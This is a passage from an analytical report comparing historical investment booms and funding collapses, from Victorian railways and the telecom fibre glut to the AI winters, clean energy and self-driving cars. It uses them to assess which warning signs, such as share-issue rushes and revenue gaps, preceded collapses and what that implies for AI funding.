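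Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic on American backbones, the main long-distance links of the internet, grew from 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000. That is an increase of 13 to 23 times in four years, whereas tenfold growth each year would have multiplied traffic by 10,000. They also calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, every American internet user would have been receiving about five megabits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. That is some 90 times what a dial-up modem could carry.

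Few people checked the belief that traffic would fill any link, though anyone could have done the sum. When JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its transatlantic link in May 1998, it announced that "usage of the new capacity has been brisk", which seemed to confirm the belief. But JANET's own daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third, and that weekday use of the link fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%.

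A company that forecast traffic growth correctly could still fail when its competitors overestimated it. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, based its business plan on traffic doubling each year and assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. The rivals, many of them drawn in by the myth of much faster growth, managed to get them, and Global Crossing went bankrupt.

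As a result, the price of a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002, according to the Richmond Fed. Companies that had borrowed to build could not repay their lenders at such prices, and *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) notes that these were the companies the crash wiped out. Internet services were also still a small business, bringing in under $25 billion in 2000 by Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate, when the American telephone industry as a whole took in around $300 billion.

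The best-known figure about this glut, that 85–95% of the fibre was unused, is reported for two different dates. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, applies it to fibre laid in the 1990s, four years after the crash, while Goswami gives the same range for the peak of the boom. If traffic doubled every year, it grew 16-fold in four years, and both reports could be true only if better equipment let the fibres already in use carry nearly all of the extra traffic. The figure exaggerates the waste, because much of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench and installing the duct. Once a company has paid for a trench, it makes sense to lay plenty of spare fibre in it.

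### Build-outs that did not collapse

American phone and cable companies built their 4G mobile networks in the 2010s without a comparable fall in investment. Their combined investment rose from $64.5 billion in 2009 to $80.8 billion in 2019, and the largest drop was about 4%, between 2014 and 2016, according to USTelecom's *2020 Broadband Capex Report* (2021). That total could hide a deeper fall in mobile spending alone. Investment fell more during the next round of building, for 5G and for people working from home. It dropped 12.5% between 2022 and 2024, still far less than 30%, as interest rates rose and companies used up stockpiled equipment, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025).

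Cloud data centers are the closer precedent for AI, since several of the companies building AI also built them. The best record of the spending is in company accounts, which mix data centers with offices and other property. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $4 billion in 2010 to $25 billion in 2018. It fell 11% over the next two years, while Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, and then began to rise again.

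Slower growth can explain why the 4G build-out survived, but not why the cloud build-out did. 4G investment grew only 25% in ten years, which was hardly a boom, so the case shows that infrastructure spending can be steady but is little evidence of what happens when it isn't. In the cloud build-out, Alphabet's capex grew about 26% a year from 2010 to 2018, faster than the 21% a year at which telecom investment grew from 1996 to 2000.

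The source of the money is a more likely explanation. Mobile operators and Alphabet had large existing businesses whose customers paid for the construction. They could keep building through a bad year in the markets, as the technology firms did in 2022, whereas a new fibre network or an American railroad had to keep finding investors. Borrowing cannot fully explain the collapses, because the British railways of the 1840s raised most of their money from shareholders and collapsed further than the telecoms did.

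Whether a project can earn money before it is finished may also matter. A data center can earn money as soon as it opens, so its owner can see how quickly customers fill it before building the next, whereas a railway from London to Scotland earns little until the track joins up. Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London who studies technological revolutions, tells Transformer that the purpose of bubbles is to raise enough money to complete a network before anyone can use any part of it profitably. If so, networks should be especially prone to collapse, because their investors learn about demand only after spending most of the money.

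There are too few cases to tell how much each of these differences contributed. The cases are also famous, which raises the same hindsight problem as the list of major innovations. Hardly anyone has written about Britain's third great railway mania, in the 1860s, though it was about as large in money terms as that of the 1840s. Build-outs that ended quietly must be even easier to overlook.

### Why building continued after prices fell

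British railway shares peaked in the middle of 1845 and fell fairly steadily for about four years. But investment more than doubled in 1846 and rose by almost half in 1847. Nearly nine tenths of the money Britain put into railways from 1844 to 1850 went in after 1845.

Railway companies needed an act of Parliament to force landowners to sell. The number of miles Parliament approved each year began to fall much sooner than spending did.

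| Year | Miles approved | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million |

Railway approvals fell by 70% in 1847, the year spending peaked. Companies usually took about a year to start work on an approved line and several more to complete it, so in 1847 they were paying for decisions they had made in 1845 and 1846.

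Shareholders could have abandoned partly built railways, but finishing them usually made sense. Suppose a line will cost £1 million, and its owners have spent £600,000 when they learn that it will be worth only £500,000. They would not start such a project knowing this, but spending another £400,000 will give them a line worth £500,000, so they lose less by finishing it. Odlyzko says that shareholders in 1850 reasoned in much this way, without any enthusiasm. Companies did abandon many lines on which they had spent less. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of railway during the mania, and only about half of that existed by the early 1850s.

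The telecom bust followed the same pattern, but faster. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology shares, peaked in March 2000 and had fallen 78% by October 2002. Telecom investment in 2001 was only 6% lower than in 2000 and still well above its 1999 level. In 2002 it fell to 39% below its peak.

American railroads in 1873 are the exception, possibly because of how they raised money. A British company could call on its shareholders for instalments they already owed, but an American company that needed to sell new bonds to pay for the next stretch of track had to stop when nobody bought them. Two cases are too few to prove this explanation, but they are a reason to ask how much of a project's funding its builders have already secured.

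Yearly British railway investment fell 30% below its peak between three and four years after share prices peaked. Telecom investment took about two years to fall as far. If AI follows either example, a stock market crash in 2027 would not cause a funding collapse until 2029 or later, too late to affect AI due in 2028. But if AI companies turn out to depend on selling new debt every few months, they could lose funding before share prices fall.

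### What a collapse leaves behind

Some people take comfort that even if investors lose their money, everyone else keeps what the money built. Goswami calls the AI boom a "productive bubble" for this reason and thinks the infrastructure will very likely outlast the firms paying for it. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble*, the historian Lee Vinsel describes a stronger version of this argument, that bubbles are useful because they get things funded that no sober investor would pay for.

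British railways support this view well. Odlyzko tells Transformer that almost all the finished lines were used, because even the disappointing ones earned enough to cover their running costs. Britain ended up with the best transport network in the world. Many people partly credited it for the long Victorian boom that followed, although historians still debate how much it contributed. After the telecom crash, cheap bandwidth likewise made possible businesses that would previously have cost too much to run.

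Other booms left less behind. European mobile operators spent around €100 billion on licences to use the airwaves for 3G, which Odlyzko ranks with American fibre as one of the two great investment disasters of the period. The licence fees went to governments and paid for no infrastructure. EconoFact points out that railroads soon made American canals redundant. People who argue from history that bubbles leave useful things behind tend to think of examples that are still in use.

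The main difficulty for AI is that its hardware has a short useful life. A railway's continuous strip of land between two cities is still valuable after a century. Fibre wears out sooner, but the ducts last for decades, and pulling new fibre through an old duct is fairly cheap. According to Transformer, the builders of AI data centers expect them to be useful for perhaps three to five years, because newer chips soon make the old ones uneconomic. Goswami estimates that demand took about a decade to catch up with the fibre laid in the 1990s. AI chips left idle that long would be worthless before anyone needed them.

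The experts whom Transformer interviewed disagree about how much would be left. Perez doesn't think AI data centers are infrastructure, which she defines as something that opens up new markets, as canals, railways and the telegraph did. She compares a data center to a very expensive steel plant because it makes a product that its owner sells over the internet. Her objection is partly a matter of definition, since a steel plant can be very useful to whoever buys it cheaply out of bankruptcy. But it weakens the analogy with railways, because a steel plant mainly benefits people who want steel.

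Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, has more practical doubts about reusing AI data centers. AI chips are good at mathematics but poor at most other data center work, such as storage and backup. Many of the new sites are also in remote places with cheap land and power, far from customers who might want them for something else. He finds it easier to imagine new uses for an old Chicago printing plant that now houses a data center than for a huge data center in the middle of Louisiana.

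The point about distance seems weak. A reader of the article replied that a signal can cross the United States and return in under a tenth of a second, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin an answer. The point about specialised chips is stronger, but it matters mainly if people stop wanting AI. Use of railways and the internet kept growing after investors lost faith in them, and if the same happened with AI, the chips could keep running AI models. Data center space was scarce before any collapse. In Northern Virginia, the largest American market, less than 1% of rentable space was vacant in 2024, according to Goswami.

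Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, is more hopeful and says that what the companies are building "certainly will be worth something to someone in the longer term". She is probably right, but that would be true even of a data center that sold for a tenth of its cost after its chips had become obsolete, leaving the buyer a building and a grid connection.

The evidence suggests that a collapse would leave plenty of usable computing power for a few years but little after that, unless someone paid for new chips. A finished railway can carry more passengers each year with modest further spending, which is how traffic grew so much while investment fell. Companies could likewise serve more customers with existing AI models, but training much more capable ones has so far required more computing power each time. The use of AI could therefore grow after a collapse even if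 its abilities improved more slowly than before.

The table covers each case from its peak year to the year investment stopped falling. The shares of American output are approximate, and Alphabet stands in for the builders of cloud data centers.

| Case | Yearly investment, peak to low | Fall | Share of national output at peak | Years at least 30% below peak | Main source of money | Use of the technology |
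|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | £11.0m (1839) to £4.8m (1843) | 56% | 2.0% | 4 | Individual shareholders | Miles in service doubled, 1839–43 |
| British railways, 1840s | £43.9m (1847) to £9.7m (1852) | 78% | 7.3% | 12 or more | Individual shareholders | Revenue rose 79%, 1847–52 |
| American railroads, 1870s | $429m (1871) to $106m (1876) | 75% | About 5% | 8 | Bonds | Miles of track rose 33%, 1871–76 |
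| American telecoms, 1996–2003 | $118.1bn (2000) to $57.0bn (2003) | 52% | 1.2% | 19 | Debt and shares for the new networks | Internet traffic kept growing |
| American networks in the 4G years | $78.0bn (2014) to $74.8bn (2016) | 4% | 0.4% | None | Revenue from existing customers | Internet traffic grew 3.4-fold, 2011–16 |
| Cloud data centers (Alphabet) | $25.1bn (2018) to $22.3bn (2020) | 11% | 0.1% | None | The company's own profits | Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, 2018–20 |

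## Collapses in research and venture funding, including the AI winters

Railways and telecom networks already worked when investors put large sums into them, and most of the losses came from misjudging how much customers would pay. The funders of early AI, clean energy startups and self-driving cars were paying for results that nobody had yet achieved. Such funders sometimes leave because the research disappoints them, and sometimes because their own rules change or a cheaper rival appears. Forecasters need to separate these causes, because only disappointing research suggests that the technology is harder than people thought.

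AI researchers call a period of low funding and interest an "AI winter", a phrase they adapted from "nuclear winter" in 1984. Popular histories list two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 well into the 1990s. The second was much deeper. The first hurt AI research in Britain, but in the United States it mostly changed what the government funded.

### Britain and the Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He supported computer studies of the brain and practical work on automation, but opposed the more ambitious research that aimed to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. One of his complaints was the "combinatorial explosion" in the number of possibilities a program has to search. With 10 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are 10 billion sequences, and a computer 100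 times faster could search only two steps further ahead.

This may not show a capability plateau, a period in which a technology barely improves however much its funders spend, because the council had its own reasons for wanting a critical review. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Agar (2020) also finds, in *What is science for?*, that the council steered this apparently independent review.

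The size of the cut is hard to quantify. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that AI at Edinburgh had flourished as a result of his report while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was not a neutral judge, but two other reviewers recommended the same year that Edinburgh's AI group get a significant upgrade in staff and facilities. Large-scale government funding returned in 1983, about ten years after the report, with a program called Alvey, because Britain feared Japanese competition in computing. Nobody had yet solved the combinatorial explosion.

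### American defense research in the 1970s

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972), supplied most of the American money for AI. In the 1960s it gave large sums to a few favoured laboratories without asking for specific results. That became harder after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" military use, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

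The date of this rule helps determine what caused the cuts. Haigh places it in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, but the National Research Council dates it to 1969. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace it to the defense budget for 1970 and add that Congress soon repealed it but the Defense Department kept its new practices. American funders had therefore begun to demand military results before Lighthill wrote his report. The report did prompt the department to review its own AI program, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics.

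George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, pushed hardest for practical results. He complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". The agency's computing office had spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applications, and under Heilmeier those shares roughly swapped. He kept the office's total budget flat while American prices rose about 13%, so it could buy about a tenth less.

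The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford barely fell during the American AI winter of the 1970s. The researchers mainly lost the freedom to choose what to work on. As far as these budgets show, that winter was not a funding collapse, and by 1982 the budget of DARPA's computing office had recovered to $82 million.

The field also kept growing. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Membership measures interest rather than funding, but it would be surprising if it had almost tripled while the field was severely short of money.

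Some individual programs lost all their funding. In 1971 DARPA began spending $3 million a year on computers that could understand speech, and planned to continue for ten years. The goal was a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that could understand a few speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's system, HARPY, came close to the goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had fully worked out beforehand how to test this. Some DARPA managers judged the program a failure, and the agency ended it after five years. Their disappointment does not show that the technology had stopped improving.

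### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The AI boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered by interviewing human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and said that XCON and a related system saved over $40 million a year. By 1985, companies were investing around $1 billion a year in AI, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator 2026).

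Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could do the same work for much less. Sun sold to far more customers than the Lisp machine makers did, so it could improve its computers faster.

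This cheaper rival explains the failure of the hardware companies, but not the loss of interest in expert systems. Cheaper computers should have helped expert systems by removing the need for special hardware. The main problem with expert systems was the cost of maintaining them. They could not learn, and they failed badly on cases their rules did not cover, so people had to keep updating the rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC employed 59 technical staff to do this by 1989. Few other companies could afford that. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which startups also brought from university laboratories to market in those years. Databases became standard equipment, sold by companies such as Oracle.

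DARPA's Strategic Computing program began in 1983 with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years, and one of its three showpieces was a self-driving army vehicle. Contractors struggled to meet its targets, partly because the AI did not work well enough and was hard to fit into larger systems. The Reagan administration was also cutting budgets. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders then shifted their attention from AI to very fast computers for scientific calculation. The program was over by 1993. Disappointing capability was probably the main reason it ended, but the budget cuts and the new priority made it easier to give up.

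Public funding for AI kept growing after private money fell. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $252 million in 1986, then more slowly to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed. The clearest later fall was in DARPA's budget for basic information science, which dropped 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. That budget covered more than AI, though, and DARPA also paid for AI out of larger applied programs, so its total AI funding may have fallen less.

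There is no good yearly series for private spending. By the mid-1990s the North American market for expert systems was worth about $250 million a year. The 1985 figure is about four times as large, but it also includes what companies spent on their own AI departments, so the two are not directly comparable.

Judged by attendance at AI conferences, the recovery took about 25 years. Attendance peaked in 1986, hit bottom around 1999 and regained its old level in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. This measure probably makes the winter look longer than it was, because "AI" had become an embarrassing word and people carried on similar work under names such as "business logic" and "machine learning". American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to over 900 in 1996.

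### Clean energy startups

Venture capital firms spent over $25 billion on clean energy startups from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017). Investors cut back on new companies well before 2011. They put $123 million into the first funding rounds of 16 companies in 2006 and nearly $1 billion into those of over 100 companies in 2008, according to the Clean Energy Trust. From 2009 they funded barely 25 new companies a year, about three quarters fewer. First rounds never passed $1 billion a year, so most of the $25 billion must have gone into later rounds. Many investors evidently kept paying for companies they had already backed, as railway shareholders did to finish half-built lines.

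Gaddy and colleagues compared clean energy startups with every medical and software startup that received its first venture money in the same years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech*. They found that clean energy companies developing new materials, chemicals or hardware used the most money and returned the least. Such companies often need a factory before they can show that their product is competitive, whereas a software startup can test this cheaply.

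The 2008 financial crisis contributed to the collapse, but cheaper competing products caused much of the lasting damage. Many startups were developing alternatives to ordinary silicon solar panels. Between 2008 and 2012 the price of silicon panels fell by about three quarters, largely because Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories. The American company Solyndra, which made tube-shaped panels, went bankrupt in 2011. American natural gas also became much cheaper, which made alternatives to it less attractive.

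Solar power improved very quickly while venture investors were losing their money, and the improvement was one reason they lost it. Someone who used venture funding to forecast solar prices in 2012 would have been far too pessimistic. Venture money returned on a large scale near the end of the 2010s, after about a decade, and much of it went to companies that now called themselves "climate tech".

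### Self-driving cars and crypto

Funding for self-driving startups fell by more than half between 2021 and 2022. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, a joint venture to which they had committed about $3.6 billion. Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully self-driving cars were a long way off. General Motors spent over $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended Cruise's permit.

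The technology was still improving. Alphabet's Waymo went from about 10,000 paid rides a week in spring 2023 to over 100,000 in August 2024. It raised $5.6 billion that October and $16 billion in February 2026, and the second amount was more than its three earlier rounds combined. Waymo, the leading company, got through the slump in about two years, while some of its best-funded competitors disappeared.

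Self-driving cars disappointed their funders mainly by being late. Companies had promised them for around 2020, but a car that handles almost every situation still can't carry passengers without a driver. Outsiders find it hard to see progress, because a car that goes wrong once in 1,000 miles and one that goes wrong once in 10,000 miles both need a driver. Waymo survived because Alphabet could afford to wait, while Ford chose to spend its money on simpler driver assistance.

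Crypto companies raised over $30 billion of venture capital in both 2021 and 2022, then around $10 billion in 2023, according to the crypto firm Galaxy. The fall of about two thirds followed a crash in crypto prices, higher interest rates and the failure of the exchange FTX, whose founder went to prison for fraud. Disappointing technology had little to do with the fall. In September 2022, in the middle of the crash, the developers of the Ethereum network completed a redesign that cut its electricity use by over 99%.

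Bitcoin passed its old peak price in March 2024, but venture funding for crypto was only about $11.5 billion that year and about $20 billion in 2025. Venture investors did not return as soon as prices recovered, perhaps because many of them had moved on to AI.

In *These boom-and-bust tech cycles show that if AI investment wanes, the recovery*, Grabow (2024) argues that venture capital recovers faster after each bust. He leads the venture capital practice at the accounting firm EY, and his examples are busts in the whole venture industry, which often recovers by funding something new. When venture funding grew in the 1990s, the new money went to internet companies and did not help expert systems.

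| Case | Fall in funding | Time to recover | Main cause | Technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI, 1973 | Size unclear | About 10 years | The funder's choice, helped by a real technical limit | Continued on a smaller scale |
| American AI, 1970s | Small overall, larger for basic research | By 1982 | The funder's rules | Continued |
| Expert systems, after 1987 | Perhaps three quarters | About 25 years for AI conferences | Disappointing capability and high upkeep | Moved to other methods |
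| Clean energy startups, after 2008 | About 75% fewer new companies | About 10 years | Cheaper rivals and the financial crisis | Solar power improved very quickly |
| Self-driving cars, after 2021 | Over 50% | About 2 years for the leader | Slower progress than promised | Continued at the leading company |
| Crypto, after 2022 | About two thirds | Incomplete after 3 years | Falling prices and fraud | Continued |

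### How research advanced on less money

Technical progress continued in all of these cases, although this list has the same hindsight problem as the list of major innovations. Evidence on how much progress slowed is more useful, and the longest records are for speech recognition and neural networks.

After DARPA left speech research in 1976, IBM carried on with a different method. Its researchers used large amounts of text to calculate which word was likely to follow another, instead of writing rules of grammar. By 1984 they had a system that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. DARPA began funding speech research again on a large scale that year. In 1997 the startup Dragon Systems, whose founders had worked on the original DARPA program, sold software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words that ran on an ordinary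 personal computer.

Machine translation went through a longer gap. American government funding mostly ended after a critical official review in 1966, and IBM made its breakthrough with statistical methods only in the late 1980s. IBM did not think of its speech and translation work as AI, so someone who counted only AI budgets would have missed that work.

Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, lost support even before the first winter. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Most computer scientists then dropped the subject, and the leading AI textbooks of the 1980s ignored or dismissed it. But work continued in psychology and engineering departments. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train networks with several layers.

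Ten years later banks were using neural networks from Bell Labs to read handwritten cheques. But the method did not become dominant in AI until after 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Their network ran on graphics chips, which had become a cheap source of computing power.

A shortage of money may have held neural networks back during the 26 years from 1986 to 2012, or researchers may have had to wait for better computers whatever their budgets. A rough calculation suggests that computers mattered more. If the cost of computing halved every two years, it fell by a factor of about 8,000 over that time. A budget ten times larger would have brought any given experiment forward by less than seven years, and a budget a hundred times larger by about 13. More money could also have paid for better data and more people, so the delay caused by a lack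 of funding may have been longer.

The winter may even have helped AI research. Funding in the 1980s had gone mainly to expert systems, and Communications of the ACM describes how the loss of faith in them made room for other approaches. If researchers had kept their funding by promising better expert systems, progress on neural networks might have been delayed even longer. However, a collapse helps in this way only if the boom backed the wrong method. If present methods can lead to very capable AI, a collapse would take money away from them.

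### Where the comparison with today's AI fails

AI progress during the winters depended on computers getting cheaper, and other industries paid for that. Offices bought personal computers and video game players bought graphics chips, so AI researchers could wait a few years and run experiments they had previously been unable to afford. The winters understate how much a funding collapse would slow AI progress today, because AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, and a collapse in their spending would also slow the growth in computing power.

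Revenue is the main difference that makes today's AI companies less vulnerable to a loss of funding. In the 1970s AI had almost no paying customers, so its funding depended on persuading a few officials that success was near. The expert system companies had customers, but not enough of them found the product worth the cost of maintaining it. Today's AI companies earn large revenues from products people already use, which gives them money to continue even if the next model disappoints. But they would still need outside investors to keep up their pace unless that revenue covered the cost of training new models as well as serving existing ones.

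Differences in scale also make the 1980s hard to compare with today. Companies invested over $252 billion in AI in 2024, according to figures Senator takes from Stanford's AI Index. That is more than 80 times the $1 billion of 1985, which would be about $3 billion in 2024 prices. Senator also points out that manufacturers produced Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas some of the richest companies in the world now make AI chips. A rival that sold equally good chips for less could still take business from the leading chipmaker, but AI developers would benefit, just as expert system users should have benefited from Sun's workstations.

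Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways. The first is disillusionment, in which investors leave because the technology cannot meet inflated expectations, as happened with expert systems. The second is realism, in which the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. The third is what he calls an explosion, in which the technology fulfils its promise and transforms the world. Realism, which he considers the best outcome, could happen without a 30% fall in investment in any year.

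Present AI most resembles the first winter in how few funders it has. DARPA supplied most American AI money in the 1970s, and a single director could redirect the field. Today a handful of technology companies pay for most of the computing power. They are much richer than DARPA was, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* reports that in mid-2025 their capital spending took only 60% of the cash from their operations. A bad year is therefore less likely to force them to stop, but rich companies can differ in whether they choose to continue, as Alphabet and General Motors did with self-driving cars.

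## Warning signs that came before past collapses

Funders abandoned railways, expert systems and clean energy for different reasons, but people who warn of an AI collapse tend to look for the same few signs. A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often before collapses than in booms that continue. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, illustrates this with racehorses. Even if every champion ate plenty of oats, we can't tell whether oats helped without checking what the losing horses ate.

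Six signs come up most often: a gap between revenue and spending, rising capital costs, a capability plateau, heavy borrowing, suppliers that finance their customers, and a rush of share issues.

### How the six signs work

Companies that spend more on a technology than customers pay for it need investors to cover the difference, and those investors can stop funding them. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argues that what people pay to use AI models has to cover the chips, the data centers and the software, however many companies the money passes through. But almost every new technology starts with a gap between spending and revenue, because companies have to build before they can sell. Uber lost $33 billion over fourteen years, by American Affairs' count, and is now profitable. The size of the gap also depends on which revenue one counts. Alphabet's capital spending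 in 2018 was over four times the revenue of its cloud business, but less than a fifth of its total revenue.

Rising capital costs make distant profits less attractive. A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth $74 today at an interest rate of 3%, but only $56 at 6%. The Bank of England raised its rate from 2.5% in 1845 to 8% in October 1847, the year British railway investment peaked. The US Federal Reserve raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5% in the year before the telecom bust. But it also raised its rate from near zero to about 2.5% between 2015 and 2018, and companies kept building mobile networks and cloud data centers.

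A capability plateau matters most when investors are paying for abilities that a technology doesn't have yet. Expert systems are the clearest example. But most of the technologies that lost their funding kept improving, so steady progress is weak evidence that funding is safe.

Heavy borrowing is dangerous because a borrower owes fixed payments whatever it earns, and often needs new loans to repay old ones. If lenders refuse, the borrower has to stop building at once, as many American railroads did in 1873. A company with reliable income can carry much more debt. In 2013, in the middle of the 4G build-out, Verizon sold $49 billion of bonds to buy out its partner in its mobile business, and its customers' monthly payments covered the interest.

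A supplier finances its customers when it lends them money to buy its products or invests in them. Its sales then look like customer demand, although some of the money is its own. If a customer fails, the supplier loses both future sales and the money it lent. By 2000 Lucent, a large American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. Supplier finance can also be ordinary business, and General Motors has helped people buy its cars on credit since 1919. The risk is much greater when all the customers depend on the same boom.

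Companies rush to sell shares when investors will pay high prices, and the money then lets too many competitors build the same thing. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, 127 aircraft and airline companies sold shares to the public after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927. But companies also sell shares to fund good projects, so a rush of share sales could equally be a sign of a healthy industry.

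### Hits and false alarms

The table gives scores for thirteen cases, eight of which ended in a funding collapse. A dash means a sign doesn't apply because a government paid for the research. The scores are judgements made with hindsight, and another historian might change several of them.

| Case | Collapse | Revenue gap | Rising capital costs | Plateau | Heavy borrowing | Supplier finance | Share rush |
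|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| American railroads, 1870s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| American telecoms, 1996–2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Clean energy startups, 2000s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
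| Self-driving cars, to 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Crypto, to 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| American networks, 4G years | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| American networks, 5G years | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud data centers | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| American AI, 1970s | No | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| British AI, 1973 | Unclear | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
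| **Hits** | | 6 of 8, 2 partly | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8, 1 partly | 2 of 8, 1 partly | 1 of 8, 1 partly | 6 of 8, 1 partly |
| **False alarms** | | 0 of 3, 1 partly | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4, 1 partly | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Capital costs rose before every collapse, but they also rose during every privately funded boom that survived, so rising costs alone are nearly useless as a warning sign. Interest rates usually rise at some point in a boom that lasts several years. Heavy borrowing was more common among the booms that survived than among those that collapsed.

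A rush of share issues has the best record as a warning sign of collapse, followed by a revenue gap. The evidence is thin because only three privately funded booms survived, and two of those involved mostly the same phone and cable companies about ten years apart. In all three, companies paid for construction with money from their existing businesses. Both signs may therefore show only whether builders depended on new investors, though that would still be useful to know.

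### What marked the run-ups that crashed

Greenwood and colleagues provide a better test for share prices, because 19 of the 40 run-ups they studied did not end in a crash. They counted a run-up when an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, and compared 11 signs measured in the month an industry first met that threshold. The table shows eight of them.

| Sign | 21 run-ups that crashed | 19 that did not | Result after correction |
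|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (the part of the two-year return that came in the second year) | 123 points | 91 points | Passes the strict test |
| Change over a year in the industry's volatility rank, out of 100 | Up 9 places | Down 3 places | Passes the strict test if one-sided |
| Lead of newer firms' shares over older firms' | 5 points | −2 points | Passes the strict test if one-sided |
| Firms that sold new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% | Passes the looser test |
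| Price of the whole market relative to ten years' average earnings | 25 | 19 | Passes the looser test |
| Firms' accounting value relative to market value | 0.29 | 0.44 | Passes the looser test |
| Sales growth | 29% | 23% | Fails |
| Share trading rank, out of 100 | 67 | 70 | Fails |

Sales growth did not distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that did not, because it was high in both groups. Fast revenue growth is therefore little protection against a crash in an industry's shares. Heavy trading, which many people associate with manias, was slightly more common in the run-ups that did not crash.

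The warning sign is that newer firms had done better than older ones in the same industry, perhaps because investors had started to prefer companies with no record to judge them by. This does not mean the industry's firms were young overall, since in the American data the industries that crashed had older firms, on average, than those that did not. (The paper's discussion describes them as younger, but its table shows the reverse.)

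The corrections in the last column account for luck. Suppose someone tests 11 worthless signs, each with a 5% chance of seeming to work. If the signs are independent, the chance that at least one will seem to work is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The strict correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. Keeping the total risk at 10% therefore requires each sign to show a difference that would arise by luck less than 0.9% of the time. Only acceleration passes, though rising volatility and the lead of newer firms also pass in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the study specified.

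This correction is so strict that it will probably reject some real signs. The looser test allows some mistakes but limits them to about a tenth of the signs it accepts. It ranks the 11 signs from strongest to weakest and raises the threshold at each step, so the strongest needs a p-value below 0.9%, the second below 1.8%, and so on. Six signs pass, and on average fewer than one of the six should be a fluke.

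Neither correction can make up for the small number of separate booms, which was Richardson's objection. The study treats run-ups from the same calendar year as related, but the internet boom's run-ups began in both 1999 and 2000, so the study partly counts that boom twice. The study's 107 foreign run-ups are somewhat reassuring, because eight signs pass the looser test there, including all six from the American data. New share issues were a weaker sign abroad, where 58% of firms had issued shares in the run-ups that crashed, compared with 43% in the others.

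Acceleration also partly measures how far prices had risen, which already predicts crashes, so it is less useful as a separate warning sign. On average, American industries that later crashed and those that did not both gained about 50% in the first year. In the second year, the industries that later crashed gained roughly another 82%, and the others gained roughly 60%.

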